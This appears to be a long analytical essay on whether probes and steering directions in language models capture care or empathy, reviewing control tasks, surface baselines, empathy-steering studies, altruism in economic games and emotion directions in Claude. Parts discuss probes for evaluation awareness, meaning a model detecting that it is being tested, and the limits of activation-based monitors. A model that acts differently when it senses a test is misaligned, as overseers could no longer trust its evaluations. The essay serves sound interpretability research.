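Noël's paper studies how directions are built. It tests evaluation awareness and, in a smaller check, refusal, but not care. Still, anyone who builds a care direction faces the same choice of wording. Cadile's caring prompt described an assistant that values human wellbeing, but it could just as well have described a devoted parent, a night nurse or a lawyer who fights for her clients. An experiment with several such framings would show whether care directions are more stable than the ones Noël measured.

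### What a meaningless direction can score

A high score is informative only if a meaningless direction would score lower. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, when most probes were classifiers trained to identify grammatical features. Such a classifier could learn to tell nouns from verbs using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Researchers took its accuracy as evidence that ELMo represented grammar, but the classifier might have learned the distinction from its own training.

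Hewitt and Liang's control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so its high accuracy on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe did almost as well on the real task, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% on the random one. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, after a probe that seemed to learn little on its own scored 74.48% on them.

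A difference of means can memorize little because it is only one average minus another, so Noël adapted the control. Manek had computed a direction from the 204 pairs of prompts in the released data by subtracting one side of every pair from the other. Noël instead chose at random which side of each pair to subtract. The resulting direction carried no information about evaluation, but it scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. It scored higher than the published direction in two of the eight combinations of model and prompt format.

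Part of the explanation is that the test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary prompts were real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts, not model activations, told the two sets apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" in the test prompts and "write" in the ordinary prompts helped distinguish them. When two sets differ this much, even random directions separate them to some degree, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. The published score also takes the best result across dozens of layers and counts separation regardless of which set scores higher, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

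Noël does not conclude that models fail to represent being tested. One earlier finding also held up after a correction for luck in the choice of layer. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.600 between score and size across 15 models, and the correction lowered it only to 0.561. Noël could not run the stronger coin-toss control on their data.

Another control randomizes the network instead of the labels. Researchers were already using it when Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to complement it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a new case for it. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe on the activations of BERT, a language model, predicted better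 than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive, even though the model's weights were random. The paper proposes running every analysis on a randomized version of the network as well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break each activation into a small number of directions called features. The researchers froze some parts of the autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The researchers also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the designs recovered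 only 7% to 9% of the features.

A random network is a weak control for a care direction, because a trained model surely represents warm writing better than an untrained one does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it as an error in its own right. Its example is citing a probe's ability to find a concept as evidence that the network computes with that concept. Inferring a motive from how well a direction separates two sets of texts is the same error, however clearly the trained model outperforms a random network.

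### Reading a meaning off the highest-scoring texts

Researchers often check what a direction means by looking at the texts that score highest on it. If the top ten are all texts like a hospice nurse's diary or a letter to a grieving friend, the direction seems to represent care.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this goes wrong. They ran BERT on sentences from four collections and looked at which ones most strongly activated individual neurons (single numbers in the activation). Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to events with dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and in novels, to characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

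The researchers annotated the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

They offer two main explanations: each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of activations, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, which tend to have something in common. These top examples show what lies at the edge of the collection, which may have little to do with how the model uses the direction. A care direction checked only on counselling transcripts could pass the check just because its top examples are neighbours.

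Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a related problem in sparse autoencoders, a newer tool. A feature's top examples show when it is active but not when it fails to activate. The researchers gave a language model these examples, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Most features did well, but among 1,347 that looked highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so bad texts do not explain most of the failures. A "care" feature with this defect could be active on every tender passage a researcher inspects but fail to activate on many similar ones.

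### What better designs can and cannot repair

A crossed design removes a confound by including every combination of the confound and the property of interest. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to separate whether a prompt is a test from how it is formatted. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks and have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, while ordinary requests are casual messages. Devbunova added the missing combinations by rewriting real user requests in benchmark format and using the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as casual test prompts. The table shows how often two probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each kind of prompt as a test.

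| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and casual requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast had learned to recognize the layout. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. Training on all four kinds of prompt corrected most of the errors, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that the crossed design recovers a genuine signal of context. That conclusion may be too strong, because the new probe was tested on prompts from the same four collections it was trained on. It might have learned to recognize the dialogue benchmark, which Devbunova calls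 an approximation of a casual test.

A crossed design for care would include cold texts by people who care and warm texts by people who don't. In the invented example, fully crossing the three confounds (topic, tone and instruction) with motive would bring their gaps to zero. If the crossing removed only 95% of each gap, the remaining gaps would be 0.05 in topic and 0.1 in both tone and instruction. The direction's cosine with motive would rise from 0.03 to about 0.55, but the confounds would still account for more than half of the direction's squared length.

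When researchers can't write every combination, they can shuffle labels within groups that share a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. For care, one could group texts by warmth and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe that did much better on the real labels would be detecting something besides warmth.

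Averaging the directions from many framings reduces the effect of each framing's quirks. As a rough calculation, suppose that care directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37, as in Noël's experiment, and that their idiosyncratic parts were independent. A single direction would have a cosine of about 0.61 with the part that all the framings share, and the average of nine would have a cosine of about 0.92 with it. But if every caring prompt that researchers think to write is warm, the shared part will include warmth, and averaging will preserve it.

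Surface-only baselines, such as word counts, show whether a test is too easy. When word counts alone reach 0.993, a probe's high score on the same data is weak evidence that the model represents anything deeper. Activation probes do sometimes perform much better than these baselines. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting sentiment from activations, against 0.83 from words and word pairs, which miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad". *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than an activation probe on data unlike its training set.

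Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) make the most demanding comparison of this sort in *Structured but Silent*. Their probes predict what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing something in the world. To hold topic fixed, they wrote eight requests for each scenario, one for each combination of requirements. They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One of these mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. In four models, the probes beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a sentence's meaning) by 20 to 24 percentage points.

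The swindler's letter and the rescuer's scolding would be good test cases for care because their tone is misleading. If a probe classified both correctly, it would be detecting more than tone, and a researcher could fairly say that the model represents who is trying to help whom. But that representation would still be about the people in the text. Beating a surface baseline wouldn't rule out that the probe detects care the text attributes to a character, because identifying which character cares about which requires understanding the passage.

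None of these designs can create a difference in the model's own motive. A model may favour the same outcomes when it reads about a kind nurse as when it reads about an efficient manager. If so, its motive is the same across the two sets of passages, and removing every confound would leave only noise. A prompt that gives the model itself a caring role might change what it favours while the role lasts, but researchers would need to see it make different choices to know that it had.

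## What experiments on empathy directions have found

The experiments closest to studying a care direction are about empathy. Cadile's study is the closest to a test of motivation because it defines empathy as "the willingness to divert from a requested goal to address an observed need", even if that makes the goal harder to achieve. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) and *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead study how much empathy a reply expresses, for example by showing warmth or understanding.

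### Giving up a task and expressing sympathy

Cadile took situations from Empathy-in-Action, a benchmark with five game-like scenarios called Food Delivery, The Listener, The Maze, The Protector and The Duel. In each, the model's goal competes with somebody's need. In The Protector, the model is supposed to collect coins but sees someone being harassed. The Listener involves a person at risk of suicide. A model that actually played these games would have to choose between its score and helping the other character, and that choice could show care influencing what the model does.

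Cadile built the direction from pairs of passages, however, rather than from such choices. Other models had written the 50 pairs in response to the caring and uncaring system prompts, and Cadile used 35 pairs to build the direction and the other 15 to test it. The caring prompt told the models to put compassion first even when it conflicted with the task, which is close to the definition of the behaviour under study. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on steering models in economic games, warns that prompts which state the decision rule leak the evaluation criteria, and reports results from such prompts only as an artificial upper bound.

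Jisun, Ha and colleagues used EPITOME, a scale that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for rating replies to people seeking emotional support online. It scores each reply from 0 to 2 on three qualities.

| Quality | Question | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Does the reply express warmth, compassion or concern? | It names the feeling explicitly |
| Interpretations | Does it communicate understanding of the person's experiences and feelings? | It also paraphrases them, guesses at them or compares them with similar experiences |
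| Explorations | Does it try to explore those experiences and feelings? | It asks about something specific |

EPITOME measures what a reply communicates, not what its writer would give up for the other person. A swindler could score 2 on all three scales by telling a widow that he is sorry, that the house must feel empty now, and that he wonders how she has slept since the funeral. A rescuer who tells a swimmer to stay inside the buoys would score 0 on all three.

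The Reddit replies have one advantage over Cadile's passages. People wrote them for their own reasons, and human annotators scored them afterwards. No one gave half the writers a system prompt to be kind, so a direction built from these replies can't simply reflect which instruction the writer followed. It can still reflect tone, but EPITOME's definition of empathy includes tone.

### What the detection scores rule out

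Cadile's probe for Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of 1.0 at its best layer, the same as Phi-3's. The probe for Dolphin, a version of Llama trained to remove its safety guardrails, reached 0.996. With 15 passages on each side there are 225 possible comparisons, so 0.996 means the probe ranked one of them in the wrong order. Cadile chose the best of five layers using the same 15 pairs used to compute the score, which slightly inflates the results. At a less favourable layer, Qwen's probe scored 0.79.

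In one of three checks on these results, Cadile compared Phi-3's probe with 100 random directions, whose AUROC averaged 0.50. The probe did much better, so not just any direction separates the passages. But the random directions' scores had a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with the 0.11 or so expected if the two sets of passages did not differ. The passages therefore seem to differ across much of the activation space, as one would expect if they differ in tone, vocabulary and instruction all at once.

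Cadile also removed 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion" and "understanding", from the test passages, making an average of 13.5 replacements per pair. Phi-3's AUROC stayed at 1.0, and the distance between the two sets' average scores fell only from 5.2 to 4.7. Cadile concludes that the probe captures meaning instead of keywords. The result rules out a probe that responds only to those 41 words. But removing them didn't change the instruction behind each passage, the sentence structure, or the managerial style of the uncaring passages. For example, "I put down the coins and went over to her" contains no empathy words, but its writer was told to put people first.

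The probe for Dolphin, a model with its guardrails removed, worked as well as the probes for the other models. Cadile argues from this that the probes capture genuine empathic reasoning and not a by-product of safety training. The result supports the second claim but not the first, because a model can tell a compassionate passage from a managerial one without caring about anyone. If removing a model's guardrails changes how it treats people but not how well its probe works, that is a reason to doubt that the probe measures how the model treats people.

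Jisun tested more directly for surface features. For each quality, Jisun ran 100 replies scored 2 and 100 scored 0 through Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the direction. The direction for emotional reactions is called Resonance, and the one for interpretations Recognition. Jisun then gave every text a surface score, using a classifier whose only input is a sentence embedding. Regression was used to subtract the part of the probe's score that the surface score predicted.

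Both qualities remained detectable after the correction. Jisun reports the separation as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. The original directions had values from 1.33 to 2.32 on held-out texts, compared with 0.67 to 1.10 after the correction. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC fell from 0.83–0.95 to 0.68–0.78. So the activations contain something about empathic replies that the surface score does not capture, although less than one would infer from the uncorrected values.

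The correction may also remove too little or too much. A single number can't capture every feature of style, so some confounds may remain. Sentence embeddings capture meaning as well as wording, so the subtraction may have removed some information about empathy. Jisun claims only that detection survives the correction. The steering experiments used the original directions, which still contained their surface features.

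### Twelve replies from Phi-3

Cadile also asked whether the probes track behaviour. Phi-3 wrote 12 responses to the scenarios, a person scored each as 0, 1 or 2 for empathy, and Cadile compared these scores with the probe's. The correlation was 0.71, at a different layer from the one that detected empathy best. With only 12 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91.

The same 12 texts gave correlations of −0.06 with Qwen's probe and 0.18 with Dolphin's. Cadile attributes this to each model arranging its concepts differently, so that a direction from one model has no meaning in another. That would explain a failure to transfer a direction between models, but this experiment can't have involved such a transfer, because the three models' activations have different numbers of dimensions and each probe works only on its own model. If all three probes measured how empathic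 a text is, they should have ranked the texts in roughly the same order, however each model stores the concept.

There are two better explanations. The probes may have used different properties to separate the original passages, and only one of those properties happened to match the human scores. Or 12 texts may be too few to show whether the probes differ, since the confidence intervals for the three correlations overlap. Either way, Qwen's probe scored perfectly on passages written to the two prompts but had no detectable relationship with the empathy of another model's replies.

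Every score from Phi-3's probe was negative, between −10 and −24, with the empathic replies closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the probe may measure "absence of task focus" instead of empathy. The minus signs are weak evidence for this, because a projection has no natural zero, and anything that all the texts have in common can shift every score by the same amount. The suspicion is still reasonable, because the direction is the caring average minus the task-focused average, so a text can score higher either by being more caring or by being less focused on the task. Scoring passages that are neither caring nor task-focused, such as a description of a harbour in winter, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

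Another difficulty is that Cadile and Jisun mostly built their directions from text the model read rather than text it wrote. Jisun therefore computed another direction from the tokens each model generated in its own replies. Its cosine with the Recognition direction was 0.20 in Llama, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. These values are higher than expected by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the angles are still about 80 degrees.

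If reading and writing involve such different directions, a probe built from examples of other people's kindness may miss what happens when a model composes a kind reply. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Jisun sorted the model's replies by the EPITOME score of the exchange the model was responding to and did not score the replies themselves. The model also had the same system prompt, describing an empathetic counsellor, for every reply, so it could have been equally understanding in both groups. The direction would then have captured something other than how understanding the replies were.

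### How far steering moves the score

Cadile steered the models in three of the scenarios and reports success in 65.3% of cases for Qwen, 61.7% for Phi-3 and 94.4% for Dolphin. Dolphin's figure counts only steering towards empathy. When steered away from empathy, Dolphin produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" repeated. Qwen stayed coherent even at the largest strengths, according to a simple check based on keywords and repetition. Phi-3 also stayed largely coherent, but needed a strength of 20 before it became consistently more empathic.

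In one example from The Protector, Qwen noted the harassment but kept collecting coins when steered away from empathy. When steered toward empathy, it said it would step in to help the victim. In a text game, announcing a decision comes close to making it, so this is the best evidence in the study that the direction affects choices. However, Cadile leaves tests on actual gameplay to future work and reports random directions only for detection. Without a random-direction comparison for steering, it is hard to know how much of a 65% success rate to attribute to empathy. In The Listener, steering Qwen and Phi-3 succeeded only half the time. Cadile interprets this as resistance to steering in a crisis, but all three models were already at their most empathic in that game, which left little room for improvement.

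Jisun's experiment compares the effect of steering with a clearer benchmark, the natural gap. This is the difference in empathy score between a model's ordinary replies to emotional prompts and its replies to neutral ones. An EPITOME classifier scored emotional reactions from 0 to 2.

| Model | Natural gap | Gain from steering | Share of the gap | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.29 | 26% | Holds at the layer chosen after the surface correction |
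| Llama | 1.39 | 0.11 | 8% | Appears only at a layer chosen without the correction |
| Gemma | 1.29 | 0.05 | 4% | Negligible in practice |

The result for Qwen is fairly solid. The gain grew steadily with the strength of steering, and none of 12 random directions of the same length produced a gain close to it. Adding the Recognition direction didn't raise the emotional score in any of the models, so the gain isn't a general effect of steering towards anything related to empathy. GPT-4o also rated Qwen's replies as warmer, but another model used as a judge did not.

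Even so, Jisun can't say whether the replies became more empathic or only more emotionally worded. The classifier learned from human labels for emotional reactions, and Jisun built the direction from the same kind of label, so the tone confound affects both. If steering only added "I'm so sorry, that sounds truly heartbreaking" to a reply, the classifier's score would probably rise, whether or not the reply responded better to what the person is going through.

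To try to settle the question, Jisun asked six volunteers to compare steered and unsteered replies. They first judged pairs in which Jisun had written one reply to be clearly warmer or more understanding than the other. Excluding answers of "same", they picked the warmer reply 23 times out of 42 and the more understanding one 21 times out of 47, about what chance would give. They then preferred the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and saw no difference 19 times. Because they couldn't reliably recognize even the deliberate differences, their judgments of the steered replies are weak evidence either way.

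A better panel may be possible. *When large language models are reliable for judging empathic communication* (2026) compared annotations from experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 real conversations. The experts agreed well overall, but less on some components of empathy than others. The study used four frameworks, including EPITOME, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can AI help humans with empathy*.

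### Why the result for understanding is "unmeasurable"

Adding the Recognition direction left the score for understanding flat in all three models. Jisun calls this result unmeasurable rather than evidence of no effect, because the instruments might have failed to detect an effect.

The main problem was the EPITOME classifier for understanding, which scored all 617 test replies either 0 or 2, never the middle score. Its scores showed no difference between Qwen's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The two language-model judges' scores agreed well on warmth but poorly on understanding.

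Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and closing. In the middle, one reply named the person's particular experience and the other offered a generic acknowledgement. The classifier ranked 11 of the 16 pairs correctly, which could easily be luck. Steering would probably change a reply by about as much as the two replies in a pair differed, so Jisun would see a flat curve whether or not steering worked.

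When Jisun ablated the Recognition direction from every layer of Gemma, the average score for understanding was 0.11, compared with 0.31 after ablating random directions. This drop is about as large as the gap the classifier detects between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The ablation also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o tends to give longer replies higher scores. After Jisun adjusted for length, most of the drop in GPT-4o's ratings disappeared, but the drop in the classifier's scores barely changed.

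So Gemma seems to need this direction, or something entangled with it, to write replies that show understanding. This partly meets Harding's Use criterion, but only for the task of writing such replies. The ablation had no clear effect in Llama and Qwen, but with only 15 prompts, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

### Three overlapping directions

If empathy were a single quantity in a model, directions for its different aspects should point roughly the same way. Ha and colleagues computed a direction for each EPITOME quality in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, each from 100 replies that showed the quality and 100 that did not. They then steered the models' answers to 200 posts from people seeking support.

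At a middle layer and a moderate strength, steering raised the intended score for all nine combinations of direction and model. The largest of these increases was in Llama's average score for explorations, which rose from 0.15 to 0.72. But steering also changed scores it wasn't meant to affect. Steering Llama towards explorations lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.225, perhaps because questions replaced sympathetic sentences. Steering it towards emotional reactions lowered its score for interpretations by 0.15, and Jisun found a similar trade-off in Llama.

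The geometry of the directions was consistent with some of these effects. The directions for emotional reactions and explorations were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.1. The direction for interpretations pointed partly away from both, with cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 for emotional reactions and −0.45 to −0.53 for explorations. Taken at face value, this means that pushing a model to show more understanding also pushes it to ask fewer questions.

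Some of that opposition came from the choice of texts. Replies that interpret a person's feelings may contain fewer questions, so a set of highly interpretive replies can also differ from its contrast set in how many questions it contains. Ha and colleagues rebuilt Llama's directions from sets with matching scores on the other two qualities. The cosine between emotional reactions and interpretations went from −0.395 to −0.124, and the cosine between explorations and interpretations went from −0.406 to −0.137. This weakening is expected because the directions are computed by subtraction. Steering with the rebuilt directions still raised the intended scores.

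The effect on interpretations also depends heavily on which model does the scoring. At the highest strength, steering raised Mistral's score by 1.36 with the EPITOME classifier, but by only 0.15 with GPT-5-mini using the same rubric. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies an average of 1.75 out of 2, so their scores had little room to rise. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier for interpretations behaves almost like a yes-or-no test, as Jisun's did, which may exaggerate the gains.

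One of their examples shows that a reply can get the top score for interpretation even when nobody needs help. A person wrote that it had been nice to lie on the grass on the way home, and reminded everyone to enjoy nature now and then. After steering, Mistral replied that people do forget to take breaks and that time outdoors is rejuvenating. The classifier gave this reply a 2 for interpretation and the unsteered reply a 0.

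### What a persona changes

Ha and colleagues also changed how the models replied by giving them personas. The prompt "You are a cynical person" lowered the score for emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74 compared with the neutral "You are a person". "Empathetic person" raised it by 0.10 to 0.18, while "psychotherapist" slightly lowered it in all three models.

The researchers then asked how much of the change in activations lay along their three directions. For each persona, they took the average shift in activations relative to the neutral persona and computed

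f = (length of the shift's part within the three directions)² / (length of the whole shift)²

The empathy directions captured an average of between 2.6% and 3.1% of the squared shift in the three models. Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so the empathy directions clearly capture some of the shift, but about 97% of it lies outside them.

A cynical persona changes a model's vocabulary, humour and opinions as well as its empathy. Those other changes count towards the 97%, so the directions could in principle still capture all of the change in empathy. A comparison with steering is more informative. In Llama and Mistral, steering along the direction for emotional reactions changed both the empathy score and the activations' alignment with that direction. Personas could change the score considerably while barely changing the alignment, which shifted by at most 0.055 on the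 cosine scale. Among the personas, the cynical one showed the clearest link between score and alignment. In Qwen, even steering had little effect on the alignment, so the comparison is less informative for that model.

A monitor based on these directions could therefore miss much of what makes a model's replies more or less kind. A persona is an easy case because the prompt gives the reason for the change. A monitor would be more useful if it could detect changes that the prompt doesn't explain.

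### Choices with a price

All three studies mostly measured empathy as expressed in text. Cadile's definition of empathy requires a sacrifice, but the probe was trained on passages describing one, and a person graded the responses used to test it against behaviour. Both Jisun, and Ha and colleagues, say they study expressed empathy. Evidence about choices has to come from experiments in which being generous leaves the model's player with less.

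Economists often use the Dictator Game to measure generosity. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. When a language model plays, the money is imaginary, but the amount given still shows how the model weighs its own player's payoff against someone else's.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism direction for a Qwen model much as Cadile did. They instructed the model to answer 50 moral dilemmas altruistically or selfishly and took the difference of means. Although the direction came from instructed answers, it affected choices in games not used to build it. In the Dictator Game, steering raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering in the opposite direction was less reliable, and beyond a certain strength it made the model give more.

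Sun and Zhang also found that steering can have different effects on how generous a model sounds and how generously it acts. In a game where the model's player owes the other player an apology, strong steering tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave the answers but raised the money offered by only half. In a game about trusting someone after a betrayal, steering with a forgiveness direction made the model sound more forgiving but send less money. It wrote about carefully rebuilding confidence and sent around $30. The experiment covers one small model, so the size of the gap may differ in others, but it shows that an evaluator who scores only caring language can get even the sign of the effect on behavior wrong.

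Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside a Llama model for what produces its choice in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split money with another. Their prompts differed only in one word, which made the player generous or selfish. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, and sorted some of them by the words they promote. "Strategy" features promote words such as "split", "equal" and "zero", and "sentiment" features promote words such as "hate", "sad" and "fun".

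The researchers then ran the model with one prompt while copying in the features' values from the other. Changing the strategy features substantially changed how much the model gave, while changing the sentiment features had little effect. This matters for care directions because comparing warm and cold texts is most likely to identify sentiment.

Zhang and colleagues also combined features into a single steering direction, which worked with no persona in the prompt and carried over to other games. In a game where one player can entrust money to another, the average investment was 16.4% of the player's money without steering, 43.2% with steering towards generosity and 2.8% with steering towards selfishness. The same steering barely changed the answers to three arithmetic-style puzzles, so its effect wasn't simply to make the model write larger numbers.

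This is stronger evidence than anything in the three empathy studies of a quantity that affects choices, but it is less clear that the quantity is concern for the other player. The model gave away 46.4% of the money with no persona, 49.1% as a generous player and 22.1% as a selfish one. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two personas therefore comes from the selfish one, so the direction may represent selfishness and its absence, much as Cadile's may represent task focus and its absence. Steering towards generosity also moved the gifts towards an equal split, which a model following a fairness rule would also choose.

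One version of the game could help distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each gift by 4 or by 0.25 before it reached the other player, and steering changed the amounts in the expected direction with both multipliers. If the model's choices depend on how the other player fares, the multiplier should also affect how much it gives, because a dollar does much more good when it becomes four dollars than when it becomes a quarter. If the choices depend only on looking generous, the multiplier may make no difference.

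## Whose care is represented: characters, speakers and role-play

In the Dictator Game that Zhang and colleagues studied, changing one word in the prompt turned a generous player into a selfish one. The same model could play both because it had learned to predict text by many kinds of people. An angry customer types different things from a contented one, and what a mother in a novel does next depends on whom she loves, so a model predicts text better if it represents these feelings. When the model answers a user as an assistant, its activations may represent the user's love for her son, the devotion of a character in a story she has pasted in, and the sympathy that the reply is about to express.

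A care direction could respond to any of these. Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined which speakers and characters the directions respond to, and for how long.

### Building 171 directions from stories

For each of the 171 emotions, Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each on 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. Claude was instructed not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, body language and thoughts. One topic was a neighbour's dog that keeps escaping into someone's yard. In one of the "loving" stories on this topic, a man mends the fence that the dog gets through but always leaves one board loose.

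The researchers averaged Claude's activations over each story's tokens from the fiftieth onwards, when the emotion should be clear. The "loving" direction, v, is the average for the "loving" stories minus the average for the stories about all the emotions.

Both sides of this contrast are stories on the same topics by the same writer, so most differences in topic and format cancel. But when the researchers sorted the 171 emotions into ten clusters, 98 fell into those for anger, fear and despair, so the average comparison story is probably unhappy. Subtracting that average should leave some general pleasantness in the "loving" direction along with the affection.

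The researchers also removed variation that had nothing to do with emotion. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They took enough components to cover half the variance and projected them out:

v' = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − … − (v · uₖ)uₖ

where each u is a component of length 1. For example, if neutral text varied only in the third number of a three-number activation, this step would turn (3, 0, −4) into (3, 0, 0). It reduced fluctuations from token to token, and the main findings also held without it. It is unlikely to have removed warmth of tone, because the neutral dialogues contained none. Their instructions ruled out even pleasantries such as "Great question!"

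### The reading just before a reply

The directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and they feel great, and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the first digit of the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The early layers showed no systematic difference, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. The gap was widest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

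To separate the user's mood from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood. One user has put their whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. Another is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about, and a third has just found out that honey never spoils. For all eight messages, the "loving" reading was substantially higher at the colon than at the end of the user's message. The researchers take this to mean that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses.

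"Loving" rises for the honey as well as for the retirement fund and the chest pain, though only the last two give a reader reason for concern. At least part of the rise may therefore come from a friendly manner that Claude brings to every reply. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* confirms that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. A better test of concern would be whether the rise is larger when the user has more to lose.

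The reading at the colon also predicts the emotion readings in the reply. The researchers averaged the readings over the 20 tokens Claude wrote in answer to each message. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. Much of the reply's emotional content is therefore present before the first word. But eight messages are a small sample, and some of the agreement would arise even if every reply had the same tone, because an emotion that is usually strong in Claude's replies would tend to be strong at the colon as well.

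### Tender phrases and businesslike help

The researchers also followed the directions word by word through transcripts of Claude being tested. In one, a user is thrilled to be talking to an AI. The "happy" direction is active on both sides of the conversation, but "loving" is active mainly on Claude's side, so it measures something more specific than a pleasant mood.

In another transcript, a user writes nonsensical strings of technical terms and complains that an algorithm returns "blue values instead of numerical". In its reasoning, Claude considers whether the person might be confused or unwell, and "afraid" is active there. "Loving" is negative on most of the text, which is businesslike, but turns positive near the end, on phrases about being helpful and trying to understand what the person is working with.

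Noticing that a stranger may be ill is surely part of looking after him, and it happens in the businesslike part of the transcript. A monitor that averaged "loving" over the whole transcript would score this help too low, just as a probe built on tender prose would score the rescuer who scolds the swimmer too low.

Claude's response to a hypothetical user planning suicide divides in a similar way. "Loving" is active on expressions of warmth, while "desperate" is most active on direct appeals, such as asking whether the user will call a crisis line. These appeals are the part of the response most likely to keep the user alive. When a different user describes a dead grandfather sending messages through flickering lights, "loving" is strong while Claude acknowledges the comfort in this, and weakens as Claude gently explains that brains are good at finding patterns.

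The researchers picked examples like these from the transcripts where each direction was most active, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is. They do fit the researchers' general conclusion that each direction tracks the *operative* emotion, the one most relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. Anthropic explains that if Claude writes a story, the directions follow the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's at the end.

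### The present speaker and the other speaker

If the assistant's care had its own direction, researchers could measure it separately from everyone else's. To look for speaker-specific directions, researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. For each emotion, they computed four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

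The direction for the AI's emotion while the AI was speaking closely matched the direction for the person's emotion while the person was speaking. The two directions for the listener's emotion also matched each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the speaker directions. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they got much the same directions. The model seems to distinguish the speaker from the listener and to have no direction specific to the assistant, though the researchers can't rule out that they missed one.

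A high present-speaker reading therefore relates to whoever is speaking at that point in the text. If a user pastes in a tender letter to her sister, the same direction could be active on the letter and on Claude's sympathetic reply.

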